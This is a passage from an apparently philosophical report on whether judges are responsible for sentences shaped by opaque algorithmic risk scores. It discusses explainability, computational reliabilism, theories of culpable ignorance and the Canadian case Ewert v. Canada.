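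5. Whichever side he takes, his choice is then arbitrary, and he does not know whether it serves his goal.
6. So he is not directly responsible for that decision either, unless he has an explanation that lets him compare the software's reasons with his own.

Herbert has no derivative responsibility for the discrimination, because he isn't to blame for his ignorance. (Whether a judge could say the same is a separate matter.)

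If Herbert had an explanation on his desk and didn't bother to read it, he would still be "in a position to know" what it contained. Explanations therefore make it easier to blame people like Herbert, and Baum and colleagues welcome this. They think April should be able to be angry with someone and demand an apology. Without anyone to blame, she is in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though people built and used the system that harmed her. Baum and colleagues also expect managers to be more careful if they can be blamed.

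The first three steps apply to a judge without much change. The judge knows she is adding a year because of a high-risk label. If the man got that label mostly because he is young, she is also adding a year for his youth, and if he got it because he rents in a poor neighbourhood, she is adding a year for that. She isn't in a position to know whether she is doing either. In Loomis, even the state's highest court did not establish whether COMPAS counted being male against a defendant or only compared men with other men. Facts like these resemble the missing button on the spear because they change what the judge is doing to the defendant.

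It is less clear that she needs an explanation of the individual score to discover them. Baum and colleagues discuss a version of the case in which the software uses April's college, hobbies and postcode but not her race. An explanation would list these three factors, but Herbert would still have to recognise that the college is historically Black. A table of error rates by race might alert him more quickly. A judge who has seen ProPublica's error rates for Black and white defendants doesn't need the formula to realise that relying on the scores may be unfair.

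But statistics can miss discrimination too. Baum and colleagues note that software may put some group at a disadvantage even when the overall figures look fine, and that developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation. The figures also can't show whether race affected one man's score. So a judge who wants to know whether she is discriminating has some use for both the statistics and an explanation of how the score was reached.

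### When the judge and the score disagree

Steps 4 to 6 go further, because they would remove Herbert's responsibility for the decision itself. Baum and colleagues support them with a longer version of the story. Herbert has read the applications himself and put April among the best three. She has good grades from Yale, relevant experience, time abroad and a useful foreign language. The software leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so he can't weigh the reasons for its ranking against his own.

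A judge can easily end up in the same position. Say she has heard the burglar speak, knows that he has a job waiting and a sister who will take him in, and thinks he will probably stay out of trouble. Then she sees the "high risk" label. The label may reflect the fact that men with his work history rarely keep a job for long, or it may reflect old arrests that led to no conviction. According to the argument, her choice between giving him four years and five would be arbitrary.

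Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice from software is pointless if it matches the user's judgment or if his own reasons are conclusive anyway. If it conflicts with his judgment and his reasons are not conclusive, it undermines the responsibility he was supposed to bear. They infer that putting a human in charge of the final decision achieves little unless the software's advice is explained.

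Neither half of the dilemma is quite right for a judge who knows the tool's error rates. In the group of 1,000, the tool flagged 60 percent of the people who reoffended and 25 percent of those who didn't, so a flag is 2.4 times as likely for a reoffender. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, tells the judge to multiply her odds by 2.4:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 0.60/0.25

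If she put the man's chance of reoffending at 40 percent (odds of 0.40/0.60), the flag raises her estimate to 62 percent. The tool's agreement was therefore useful to her, as a second medical opinion would be. If she put his chance at 15 percent, she and the tool disagreed, and the flag raises her estimate to 30 percent. She has then settled the disagreement in a principled way without knowing how the tool works, and she might well decide that 30 percent is too low to justify another year in prison.

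Baum and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. They accept that a decision-maker can sometimes rely on the software's track record or on his own, but reply that the two records may be equally good, and that a record is hard to establish at all for a task such as finding the best applicant. The second point is fair for hiring, where nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. It is weaker for risk scores, because researchers can count rearrests, although that record is incomplete because people in prison have little opportunity to commit crimes such as burglary. Judges usually have no track record of their own to consult. Few write down a percentage for each defendant and check it years later, so the judge's 15 percent may be worth very little.

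A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the tool's evidence is independent of hers. If she arrived at 15 percent by reading the man's criminal record, and the tool flagged him because of the same record, then multiplying by 2.4 counts the record twice. If she had already taken proper account of everything the tool used, her estimate should stay at 15 percent. The right figure is probably between 15 and 30 percent, depending on how much of the tool's evidence she had already considered.

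A judge who knows only a score's error rate also needs at least a list of what went into the score. Baum and colleagues are therefore right that she lacks something she needs. They ask for more than a list of inputs, though, since a list doesn't show how strongly each input counted.

### Computational reliabilism

The main reply to arguments of this kind is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2019) developed it in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which are often too complicated for anyone to check step by step. Computational reliabilism is a version of process reliabilism, a view associated with Alvin Goldman. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people who see a cup on the table are justified in believing it is there because their eyesight is reliable, even if they don't know how vision works.

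Durán (2025) extends this to learned models in *Beyond transparency*. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán adds that a good track record isn't enough, because the algorithm must have a lasting tendency to get things right. Evidence for this tendency comes from what he calls *reliability indicators*. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and how the developers checked the results against real cases. Others concern the algorithm's basis in the relevant science and its builders' expertise. The rest concern outside scrutiny, such as whether independent researchers have replicated the results.

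None of this requires anyone to follow the algorithm's inner steps. Durán compares trusting the algorithm to trusting a microscope, where trust comes from the laws of optics, the observer's skill and a scientific community that could reject a bad observation.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the same idea to responsibility in medicine. Doctors don't fully understand how an MRI scanner works, but they understand and control it well enough to be responsible for how they use it and for mistakes it causes. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can be responsible for using opaque algorithms in the same way. They also doubt that transparency would help much, since a program that explains a black box may be just as opaque.

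Courts already accept some evidence because it is reliable, without requiring the judge to know how it was produced. A judge can convict a driver on a breath test without understanding the sensor, as long as someone has calibrated the machine and it is rarely wrong. It would be odd to say that she doesn't know what she is doing. It is unclear why a risk score should be different.

One difference between a breath test and a risk tool is how often they are right. Durán's definition requires outputs that are true most of the time, so whether a risk tool qualifies depends on what its output means. If "high risk" means that the man will reoffend, the tool in the example is right 51 percent of the time, which barely qualifies. COMPAS's predictions of violent crime, which ProPublica found to be correct 20 percent of the time, don't qualify. If "high risk" means only that the man belongs to a group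 of whom about half reoffend, a well-tested tool can be reliable. But then the judge has a justified belief about a group, whereas a breath test gives her one about the individual driver.

Expert witnesses are a closer comparison, because they give opinions that a judge often can't check. But an expert can answer questions. A psychologist who has testified that the burglar is likely to reoffend can say whether learning that he stopped drinking last year changes her opinion. Baum and colleagues emphasize that human experts give reasons for what they recommend, and they want software to do the same.

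Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a patient's brain scans. She points to the plaques in a particular region and says that she trained on thousands of such scans and that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. Peters argues that this strongly supports the diagnosis even though nobody can see into the neuroradiologist's mind, and that opaque software could in principle come with the same sort of support.

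He is probably right, but only her training and her accuracy are evidence that she is reliable. The plaques are a reason a colleague could check by looking at the scan. A judge who has only the tool's error rates is like someone who knows the neuroradiologist's track record but not about the plaques. Peters himself doesn't think accuracy is enough. His conditions for trusting the developers of scientific software include collaboration with experts in the field, continued monitoring, and explanations that are plausible and sufficiently faithful to what the software does.

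Durán's computational reliabilism also addresses a different question from the knowledge condition. It concerns whether the judge may believe the score, while the knowledge condition concerns whether she is aware of what she does when she acts on it. A person can satisfy either one without the other. Dorfman's belief that he was using arsenic was unjustified, but he knew enough to be blamed. A judge could be fully justified in believing that a man is likely to reoffend and not know that she is punishing him for being 22.

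Durán and Jongsma recognise part of this gap when they say that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups trust the algorithm and put safety first. Two judges who trusted the same score could similarly disagree about whether to add a year or order supervision.

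In a footnote, they cite COMPAS as a possible example of a reliable algorithm that has a bad influence on the people who use it. They call it "highly accurate", which overstates the accuracy of a tool whose AUC is mostly around 0.7.

### Cases where error rates fall short

The judge may have information that the tool lacks. Baum and colleagues mention a case in which software makes the best recommendation possible from the information it has. The user knows a further fact that, combined with that information, would show the recommendation to be terrible, but he can't combine the two because he doesn't know what the software relied on.

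In some cases the judge doesn't need to know how the score was reached. If a burglar had a stroke in jail and can no longer walk, she can ignore his score whatever the formula is. But suppose instead that he has stopped drinking. If alcohol use isn't one of the tool's inputs, its estimate is an average over men like him, some of whom drink, and she should lower it. If the score already takes into account that he stopped, she should leave it alone. If his form still lists him as a heavy drinker, the score is based on a mistake and someone should recalculate it. She needs the list of inputs and this man's entries to tell which case she is in, because the tool's overall error rates would be the same in all three.

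If nobody has tested a tool locally, computational reliabilism clearly and sensibly implies that a judge can't simply use an error rate from another state. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. The theory is therefore more demanding in practice than it first appears, because many states bought tools that nobody had validated locally.

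Knowing how a tool works is still useful after local testing. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal that she can't see. A classifier with a high reported success rate labels it as probably a dog and not a wolf. She doesn't know that the classifier detects wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. The success rate is accurate for pictures like those but could be badly wrong for a wolf in a meadow.

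Anyone who knew about the snow would know when to stop trusting the classifier, and the same could be true of a risk tool. Suppose the tool relies heavily on drug arrests, and police in the judge's county made far fewer of them after a policy change last year. If she knows what the tool relies on, she can suspect that its old error rates no longer apply. A new validation study would eventually show the same thing, but if it has to follow people for two years, some knowledge of the inputs is the best warning she has until it is finished.

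The hardest case for the view that reliability is enough is a tool that predicts well for bad reasons. Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the two labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photographs. (Durán treats the 0.954 as meaning that the network was right about 95 percent of the time. This is the same mistake that Justice Abrahamson made about COMPAS, but nothing in his argument depends on it.)

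Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing, on the basis of someone's face, that he was a criminal. What counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted theory of why people commit crimes. So computational reliabilism requires more than accuracy, and a judge who knew only the error rates would not meet Durán's standard.

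But a tool could pass all of Durán's tests and still be objectionable. Suppose that having a father in prison predicts reoffending, that criminologists understand why, and that independent researchers have confirmed it in the judge's county. If a tool uses this fact and the judge adds a year because of its score, she is partly punishing a man for what his father did. Most people would think that wrong, but she can't find the problem in the tool's error rates, because it doesn't come from the tool's mistakes.

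A reliabilist could answer that someone else should check for objectionable inputs so that the judge doesn't have to. That would be worth doing, since it would presumably remove some of the worst inputs, but the judge still wouldn't know about the ones that got through. Herbert's software was accredited too, which was why he had an excuse and April had nobody to blame. People also disagree about which inputs are objectionable, and a certificate can't settle that for a judge. Some judges would want youth to count in a defendant's favour and others wouldn't.

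### The opacity of human judges

Another objection to all these demands is that human judges are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors in similar ways, despite their efforts to be impartial. They also point out that a judge who has already decided what outcome would be fair may search the precedents for support. In both cases, a judge's stated reasons may not be the real causes of her decision.

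As Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand less explanation from human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand those decision-makers. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, the legal scholar Vincent Chiao wants to compare algorithms with the existing system, not with an ideal nobody has achieved. The chapter replies that one has to know what the ideal is to tell whether a change is an improvement.

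The objection has some force against the argument from the instrument. If people had to know how their conclusions arose to be responsible for acting on them, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything, because nobody can inspect their own brain. Peters argues similarly against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who thinks scientists can't take the right kind of responsibility for opaque software. He says that if opacity ruled out trust, no scientist could be trusted either.

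This objection has less force against Baum and colleagues. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithmic decisions should be explained at the level at which people normally explain their own. They borrow Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires rather than by the machinery that produces it. A judge explains her decision this way when she says that she gave four years because the man pleaded guilty and has a job. She isn't expected to describe what happened in her brain. Baum and colleagues want much the same from software: an account, which may be simplified, of which facts it treated as reasons and how strongly each one counted. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, and an unexplained label meets neither paper's standard.

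According to Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Zerilli and colleagues argue that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that such AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, and sentencing provides a good reason to do so. An advisory score doesn't replace the judge, who still brings any prejudices and hunches she has to the decision, so the defendant faces two opaque processes instead of one.

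A judge who partly replaces a hunch with a score may have a better idea of how often she is wrong, because researchers have measured the tool's errors but not hers. That is an advantage, but she can know the error rate without knowing what she is punishing the defendant for.

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh answer Zerilli and colleagues more directly, with two arguments for a double standard. They begin with the crash of Lion Air flight 610, which killed 189 people. The Boeing 737 Max's automatic system for controlling the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. Described in terms of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is true, but it leaves out the design flaw, which an engineer would need to know about.

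Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can examine and change an algorithm's design much more easily than that of a brain. They conclude that people have more responsibility for the algorithm and should by default hold it to a higher standard. Their second argument is that some learned models have no reasons that anyone could state. A neural network that recognises dogs may depend on a combination of pixel values that doesn't match any feature a person would recognise, such as an ear or a leg. It is hard to see what an explanation of its output in terms of beliefs would look like.

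The second argument doesn't apply to most of the tools in this report's earlier examples, because their inputs, such as age and number of arrests, are easy to understand. The first applies very well. Virginia prints the points for each factor on its worksheet, whereas nobody can produce such a list for a judge's own reasoning. When it is that easy to disclose what a tool counts, judges' inability to do the same for their own decisions is a poor excuse for withholding that information from them.

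### What a judge is aware of if she knows only the error rates

We can now return to the judge with the local figures of 51 and 19 percent and ask which of the four kinds of awareness she has.

She is well aware of the *consequences*, because she knows that if she adds a year for every man with this label, about half of those years will go to men who would not have reoffended. She couldn't have learned this from the formula alone, so on this point the reliabilists are right that error rates are more useful than transparency. She is also aware of the *alternatives*, because she knows that the score is advisory and that she could give four years. If she disagrees with the score, she may not know which sentence is better, but this is ordinary uncertainty about a choice she knows she has.

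The judge's awareness of the *act* is incomplete. She knows that she is adding a year because the man belongs to a group in which about half reoffend, but not whether she is also adding it because he is young or because of convictions she has already counted.

Whether the judge is aware of the act's *moral significance* depends on why the act is wrong. If the fifth year is wrong because a 51 percent chance of reoffending doesn't justify a year in prison, she has all the information she needs to see that. If it is wrong because the tool counted his father's crimes, nothing she has been told would show her this. Error rates for separate groups would help her detect some kinds of unfairness, but they wouldn't reveal that the tool counted his father's crimes.

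Opacity, then, might excuse her only for the wrongs that lay inside the score. She can't say that she didn't know what she was doing when she gave him five years, any more than Herbert could say so about rejecting April. If the year was too much for the risk, she can be to blame for it whether or not the formula was secret. Peters suggests that epistemic responsibility comes in degrees and varies with how uncertain people are. For a judge, it seems more accurate to say that she can be fully responsible for the sentence under one description and not responsible for it under another.

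To close most of the gap she would need to know what the tool counts, what it recorded about this man, and which entries raised his score the most. With that she could avoid counting his record twice, correct an outdated entry, and notice an input that she thinks a court should disregard. She wouldn't need the exact weights, or a theory of why young men reoffend more. (For a complex learned model, even this much may be hard to provide.)

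The same information would also help the judge explain the sentence to the burglar. Coeckelbergh argues that, apart from the knowledge condition, explanations matter because people affected by a decision can rightly ask for reasons. He thinks this requires the person who decides to understand enough to give a real answer, but doesn't require full technical transparency. If the burglar asks why he got five years, a judge who has only the error rates can tell him that about half the men with his label reoffend, but she can't tell him why he was given that label.

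## When ignorance about the tool is itself blameworthy

If a judge doesn't know that her risk-scoring tool counts a father's time in prison against his son, she may have an excuse for partly punishing the son for what his father did, but probably not if her ignorance is her own fault.

Suppose three judges each sentence a burglar whom the same tool has labeled "high risk", partly because his father had been in prison. Each judge sees the label and gives five years instead of four because of it.

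- Judge Abbott never received a warning about the tool. She assumes that the state checked it.
- Judge Burke received a written warning like the ones Wisconsin requires. She read that the vendor keeps its formula secret and that nobody has tested the tool locally. She asked no questions.
- Judge Castro read the same warning and wrote to the vendor to ask what had raised this man's score. The vendor refused to answer, and she used the label anyway.

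None of them knows about the father.

### Benighting acts

In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person without a true belief about whether what she later does is wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button he takes for a light switch, which starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. His benighting act might have been throwing away the fitness center's operating booklet unread, or walking past a caution sign above the button. If he is to blame for that, he may also be to blame for Mary's broken arm, even though he didn't know what the button did.

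Burke's failure to ask about the tool seems similar to John's failure to read the booklet. She could easily have asked, and a judge arguably has a duty to learn about evidence that may add a year to a man's sentence. If she is to blame for not asking, philosophers who trace blame back in this way can say that she is also to blame, derivatively, for punishing the man for his father's crimes.

But a benighting act has to cause the ignorance, and it is not obvious that Burke's silence did. If she had written to the vendor, it would presumably have refused her as it refused Castro, and she would know no more about the father than she does now. The blame can be traced to her silence only if some inquiry would have worked. For example, the probation officer who filled in the form could have told her that it includes questions about the defendant's family. If no inquiry would have worked, Burke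 may be to blame for not trying, but it is hard to see how that makes her to blame for the father's effect on the sentence.

Philosophers also disagree about how much blame carries over from the benighting act to the later one. Suppose two judges skip the same briefing, and one retires the next day while the other goes on to sentence 200 people with the tool. If they are to blame only for skipping the briefing, they are equally to blame, which seems too lenient on the second judge. If she is also to blame for the sentences, she is much more to blame than her colleague for the same lapse, only because her colleague retired. Most philosophers accept that at least some blame carries over.

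### The regress argument

Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy accept that blame can be traced, but they think it has to be traced much further back than people usually suppose. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. Nobody can simply decide what to believe. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier benighting act for which she is to blame.
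3. The conditions for blame are the same for benighting acts as for any others. Either she knew at the time that the benighting act was wrong, or she didn't know and was to blame for not knowing.
4. If she didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier benighting act that caused *that* ignorance, and the same question arises again.
5. The search can end only at something she did while consciously believing that, all things considered, it was wrong.
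6. So every blameworthy act is either an act of that kind or the result of one.

Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment in this way *akrasia*. Levy defends the first step by arguing that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could do by reasoning from considerations they are aware of. The second step seems right about Burke, who could only ask about the tool and couldn't have made herself believe that it counts fathers.

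On this argument, Abbott has an excuse unless she knowingly avoided learning about the tool. If Burke put the warning down thinking she ought to ask about it, and then didn't, she is to blame for her silence. If she thought the state would never give judges a bad tool, she is not to blame, unless that trust came from an earlier act that she knew was wrong.

Castro is the most likely of the three to be blameworthy, because she is the most likely to have asked herself whether it is wrong to use a score that nobody will explain. She is to blame if she decided that it was wrong and used the score anyway, but she has an excuse if she talked herself into thinking that one label couldn't do much harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosen thinks it is very hard to tell these two cases apart, even in oneself. He concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone is blameworthy,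 while Zimmerman and Levy conclude that few people are.

It is odd that the judge who took the most trouble is the most exposed to blame. Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy would fault our ordinary judgments rather than the argument, since they already think those judgments need revising. Most other philosophers think one of the argument's steps must be wrong, but they disagree about which.

A modest change is to require less at step 5. Philip Robichaud thinks a person can be to blame if she believed she had good reason to act differently, even if she didn't think the reason was decisive. The written warning gave Burke a reason like that. Haji points out that people also deceive themselves. In his example, Susan's friends say the government is illegitimate and nobody has to pay taxes. She wants to fit in, so she consciously agrees and doesn't pay, although underneath she still believes she should.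 If having thirty cases to get through led Burke to tell herself that the warning was just boilerplate, she may be in much the same state.

William FitzPatrick rejects step 3. He describes a ruthless businessman, Mr. Potter, who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. FitzPatrick holds that Potter is to blame for his ignorance if it comes from vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity and he could reasonably have been expected to do better. Potter's failure to see these traits as vices doesn't excuse him, on this view. Levy objects that this failure is why we can't expect Potter to change, since nothing in his own outlook gives him a reason to. The objection is stronger for Potter than for Burke, because the warning had already given her a reason to ask, whether or not she recognized her own incuriosity.

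### What the judge could have noticed

George Sher and Fernando Rudy-Hiller reject the first step. In Sher's best-known example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. This usually takes a few minutes, but this time a dispute about a punishment keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. She never knowingly did anything wrong, and she cares about the dog, but she still seems to be to blame. Sher thinks this is because she could and should have remembered the dog.

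On capacity views like these, a person meets the knowledge condition if she was aware of the relevant facts, or should and could have been. Whether she could have been depends on the evidence in front of her, her chance to think about it and her mental abilities. This is a demand to notice things, which is different from a duty to investigate.

The difference matters for the three judges. None of them had any evidence about the father, so none could have noticed that he was a factor in the score. But they could all have noticed that they had only a label and couldn't say what the extra year was for. Burke had been told this in writing, and if a busy day doesn't excuse Alessandra, it hardly excuses Burke. Abbott's case is less clear because she had no warning. Judges routinely ask where evidence comes from, so perhaps an unexplained label should have bothered her anyway. But capacity theorists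 adjust their demands to the circumstances, and her failure to notice is easier to excuse if every judge in her courthouse used the labels without comment.

Castro noticed everything she could have. Rudy-Hiller holds that a person is directly to blame for her ignorance only if no significant impediment kept her from using her abilities, and a vendor's refusal is clearly such an impediment. So she isn't to blame for not knowing about the father. But she did know that she was adding a year because of a score nobody would explain to her, and her ignorance about the father doesn't excuse that.

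Critics of capacity views say that noticing happens to people rather than being something they do, so blaming them for failing to notice seems unfair. Sher accepts that people lack control over what they notice, and gives up the control condition. Rudy-Hiller argues instead that people have enough control over what they notice and remember. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that we blame Alessandra only because the harm to the dog makes us imagine that she didn't care. But when Murray and colleagues tested how people judge such cases, they found that blame depended mostly on whether the person had a good opportunity to remember. This supports Sher's description of how people blame, though it can't show that the blame is justified.

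### Whether the judge cared enough

Other views start from Strawson's idea that blame responds to the quality of a person's will, meaning the regard she shows for other people. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for the slave's interests even if it never occurred to him that slavery might be wrong. Talbert, Elizabeth Harman and Nomy Arpaly conclude that people can be to blame without believing they are doing wrong.

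These philosophers usually still require that a person be aware of ordinary facts, such as what she is doing and what will probably result. Their view therefore has limited application to opaque scores, which mostly hide facts. If a judge knew that the tool took a defendant's father into account and thought that was fair, Talbert could blame her, while Rosen would first want to know how she came to think so. But our three judges don't know that the tool does this, and on both accounts this ignorance normally excuses them.

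Angela Smith goes further than most in arguing that even a factual lapse, such as forgetting a friend's birthday, can reveal that someone doesn't care enough. On Smith's view, how we judge Burke depends on why she asked nothing. If Burke would have asked had the defendant been a neighbour's son, her silence shows that she cared too little about this man. If she trusts every official form, including the ones about her own pension, she is probably just credulous. Abbott's failure to ask shows very little about her, since nothing had suggested to her that there was anything to ask.

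Castro's letter to the vendor shows that she cared, but what she did next is harder to reconcile with that. Someone who asks whether a dish contains nuts, gets no answer and then serves it to an allergic guest hasn't shown much concern for the guest by asking. If Castro gave the label the same weight she would have given it had the vendor answered, her letter was something of a formality.

The main objection to quality-of-will views is that people deserve blame only if it was reasonable to expect better of them, however bad their attitudes. Talbert replies that it isn't unfair to blame someone who knowingly harms us, even if she couldn't have seen that doing so was wrong. This reply is plausible from the burglar's point of view, since he presumably resents how little the judge cared about a year of his life, whatever made her that way. But it has little bearing on a judge who cared and was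 misinformed.

### Knowing that one does not know

Alexander Guerrero's principle applies to people who know they are ignorant. His example is someone who eats meat knowing that she doesn't know whether the animal has significant moral status. Guerrero thinks she is to blame for eating it, even if her uncertainty is nobody's fault, because people should hold back when they know they might be doing serious harm.

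This means we don't need to look for a benighting act. Burke and Castro both know that they don't know what is in the score, so both are to blame if they add the year. The vendor's refusal doesn't excuse Castro, because it gave her more evidence of how little she knew. Abbott has an excuse, because she never realised there was anything she didn't know.

Caution is harder in sentencing than in eating, though. Someone who isn't sure whether eating meat is wrong can have lentils instead. A judge who ignores a risk score may release a man a year earlier, and he may then burgle another house, so she risks harming someone whether or not she uses the score. Judges are also uncertain about nearly everything, including whether the witnesses told the truth, and they can't hold back whenever they are unsure.

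The principle is most convincing here because each judge would have given four years without the label, for reasons she understood and could explain. The fifth year rests entirely on a label she doesn't understand, from a tool that nobody has tested locally, and she can avoid adding that year by ignoring the label. If a local study had found that flagged men reoffended much more often than the others, ignoring the label would be riskier, and Guerrero's principle would give her less guidance. It is also less clear what caution requires when a low score would shorten a sentence, since a mistake might then harm future victims.

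### Where the verdicts differ

The table gives each view's verdict on adding the fifth year.

| | Abbott (no warning) | Burke (did not ask) | Castro (asked, got no answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy | Excused | Excused, unless she believed that she ought to ask | Excused, unless she believed that using the score was wrong |
| Sher and Rudy-Hiller | Probably excused | To blame for overlooking what she had read | Excused for not knowing about the father, but not for relying on an unexplained score |
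| Quality of will | Excused | To blame if she didn't ask because she didn't care | Depends on whether the refusal changed what she did |
| Guerrero | Excused | To blame | To blame |

They mostly agree about Abbott. They disagree about Burke because they disagree about whether a reason counts against someone who has read it but not taken it seriously. Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy say it doesn't. That seems wrong, because it would mean a court could issue warnings for years without making any judge more blameworthy, as long as the judges never thought hard about them. Burke is probably to blame for not asking, and for adding a year because of a label she had good reason to distrust.

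People disagree about Castro because they disagree about what she would be blamed for. If she would be blamed for being ignorant, she should be excused, because she did what she could to learn about the tool. But if she would be blamed for acting while ignorant, asking about the tool was not enough, and she also should not have relied on its score. Guerrero seems to be right that acting while ignorant is what matters, at least where the tool is untested and the judge has a sentence she can defend without it, as Castro had with four years.

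### Negligence, recklessness and wilful ignorance

Lawyers have their own words for faults like these. A person is negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in her position would have noticed. She is reckless if she is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without a good enough reason. She is wilfully ignorant if she strongly suspects something and avoids finding out, so that she can go on not knowing. (The words are useful here only as descriptions of fault, not of legal liability.)

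A judge who has read a written warning, has it in mind, and adds a year because of the score anyway is reckless. "Negligent" is too mild because she noticed the risk. She is wilfully ignorant only if she also kept quiet because she didn't want to hear the answer. This would be true of Burke if she suspected that an honest answer would force her to rethink a sentence she had already settled on, but not if she was merely busy.

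If Burke initialled the warning without reading it, or read it two years ago and forgot, she was negligent. Any recklessness on her part extends only to the risks the warning mentions. A judge who reads that the tool is untested and its formula is secret has not learned that it might take a man's father into account, so she is at most negligent about that. Castro was neither negligent nor wilfully ignorant, but she too was reckless if she gave the label its full weight.

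Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, and these judges could argue that theirs was justified because the state gave them the score and told them they could consider it. That is a fair defence for a judge who gives the label a little weight and has independent reasons for her sentence. It wouldn't help a Wisconsin judge who added a year because of the label, since Loomis doesn't allow judges to use the score to decide how severe a sentence should be.

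Criminal law is closer to Guerrero here than to Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy. To be reckless, a person has to know about the risk, but she doesn't have to believe that taking it is wrong.

### Ewert v. Canada

The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the country's federal prisons, spent eighteen years in roughly Burke's position. It knew of doubts about its risk tools and kept using them without finding out whether the doubts were justified. This led to *Ewert v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2018.

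Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, after strangling and sexually assaulting two women in separate attacks in 1984. He challenged five tools:

- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which psychologists designed to assess psychopathy but also use to assess the risk of reoffending;
- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG), which assess the risk of violent reoffending;
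- the Static-99, which estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending;
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which assesses the risk of sexual reoffending in connection with treatment.

The tools' developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. The prison service used scores from some of the tools as one factor in setting Ewert's security level, refusing him escorted absences, and deciding whether to recommend parole. The issue was that nobody knew whether the scores meant the same thing for an Indigenous prisoner, not that the formulas were secret.

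Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service admitted that there were open questions and that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an independent opinion but never did. In June 2005 it closed his grievance, explaining that it was reviewing its tools. The federal courts rejected his application in 2007 and his appeal in 2008, partly because of that review. The judge who tried his case in 2015 found no evidence that anyone had finished the review.

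At the trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people. He couldn't say how large the difference was, and thought it might be tolerable or profound. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid, but the judge found her evidence of little help and ruled for Ewert. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2016 because Ewert hadn't shown that the tools gave false results, or were likely to. In the legal commentary *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, Matychuk notes that Ewert had little direct evidence of bias.

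The Supreme Court decided that the prisoner didn't have to prove the scores were inaccurate. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covered record-keeping, not test scores. Seven of the nine judges held that a score is information about an offender, and that the question was whether the service had taken reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information. In practice, a prisoner may have to show some reason for doubt. In this case the doubts were old and credible, and research was feasible. The service had already studied some of its other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

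All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To show that relying on the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that using them had no rational connection to predicting risk, and Hart's evidence didn't prove that. His equality claim failed because he hadn't shown that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Ewert also proposed, without much argument, a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law, which the court declined to recognise.

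He won a declaration that the service had broken its statutory duty. The declaration didn't overturn any decision about him or stop the service from using the tools, but the court said that to keep using them, the service had to research whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

Justices Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté dissented on the statute. They thought the service would break this duty if it recorded a score in the 98th percentile as the 89th, but that the validity of the test was a matter for other proceedings. They also asked how finely the service would have to divide people, and whether it would need separate studies of Métis prisoners or of people who live on reserves. This is a reasonable worry about any duty to inquire, because there is always another untested subgroup, but it is a better argument for limiting the research than for doing none in eighteen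 years.

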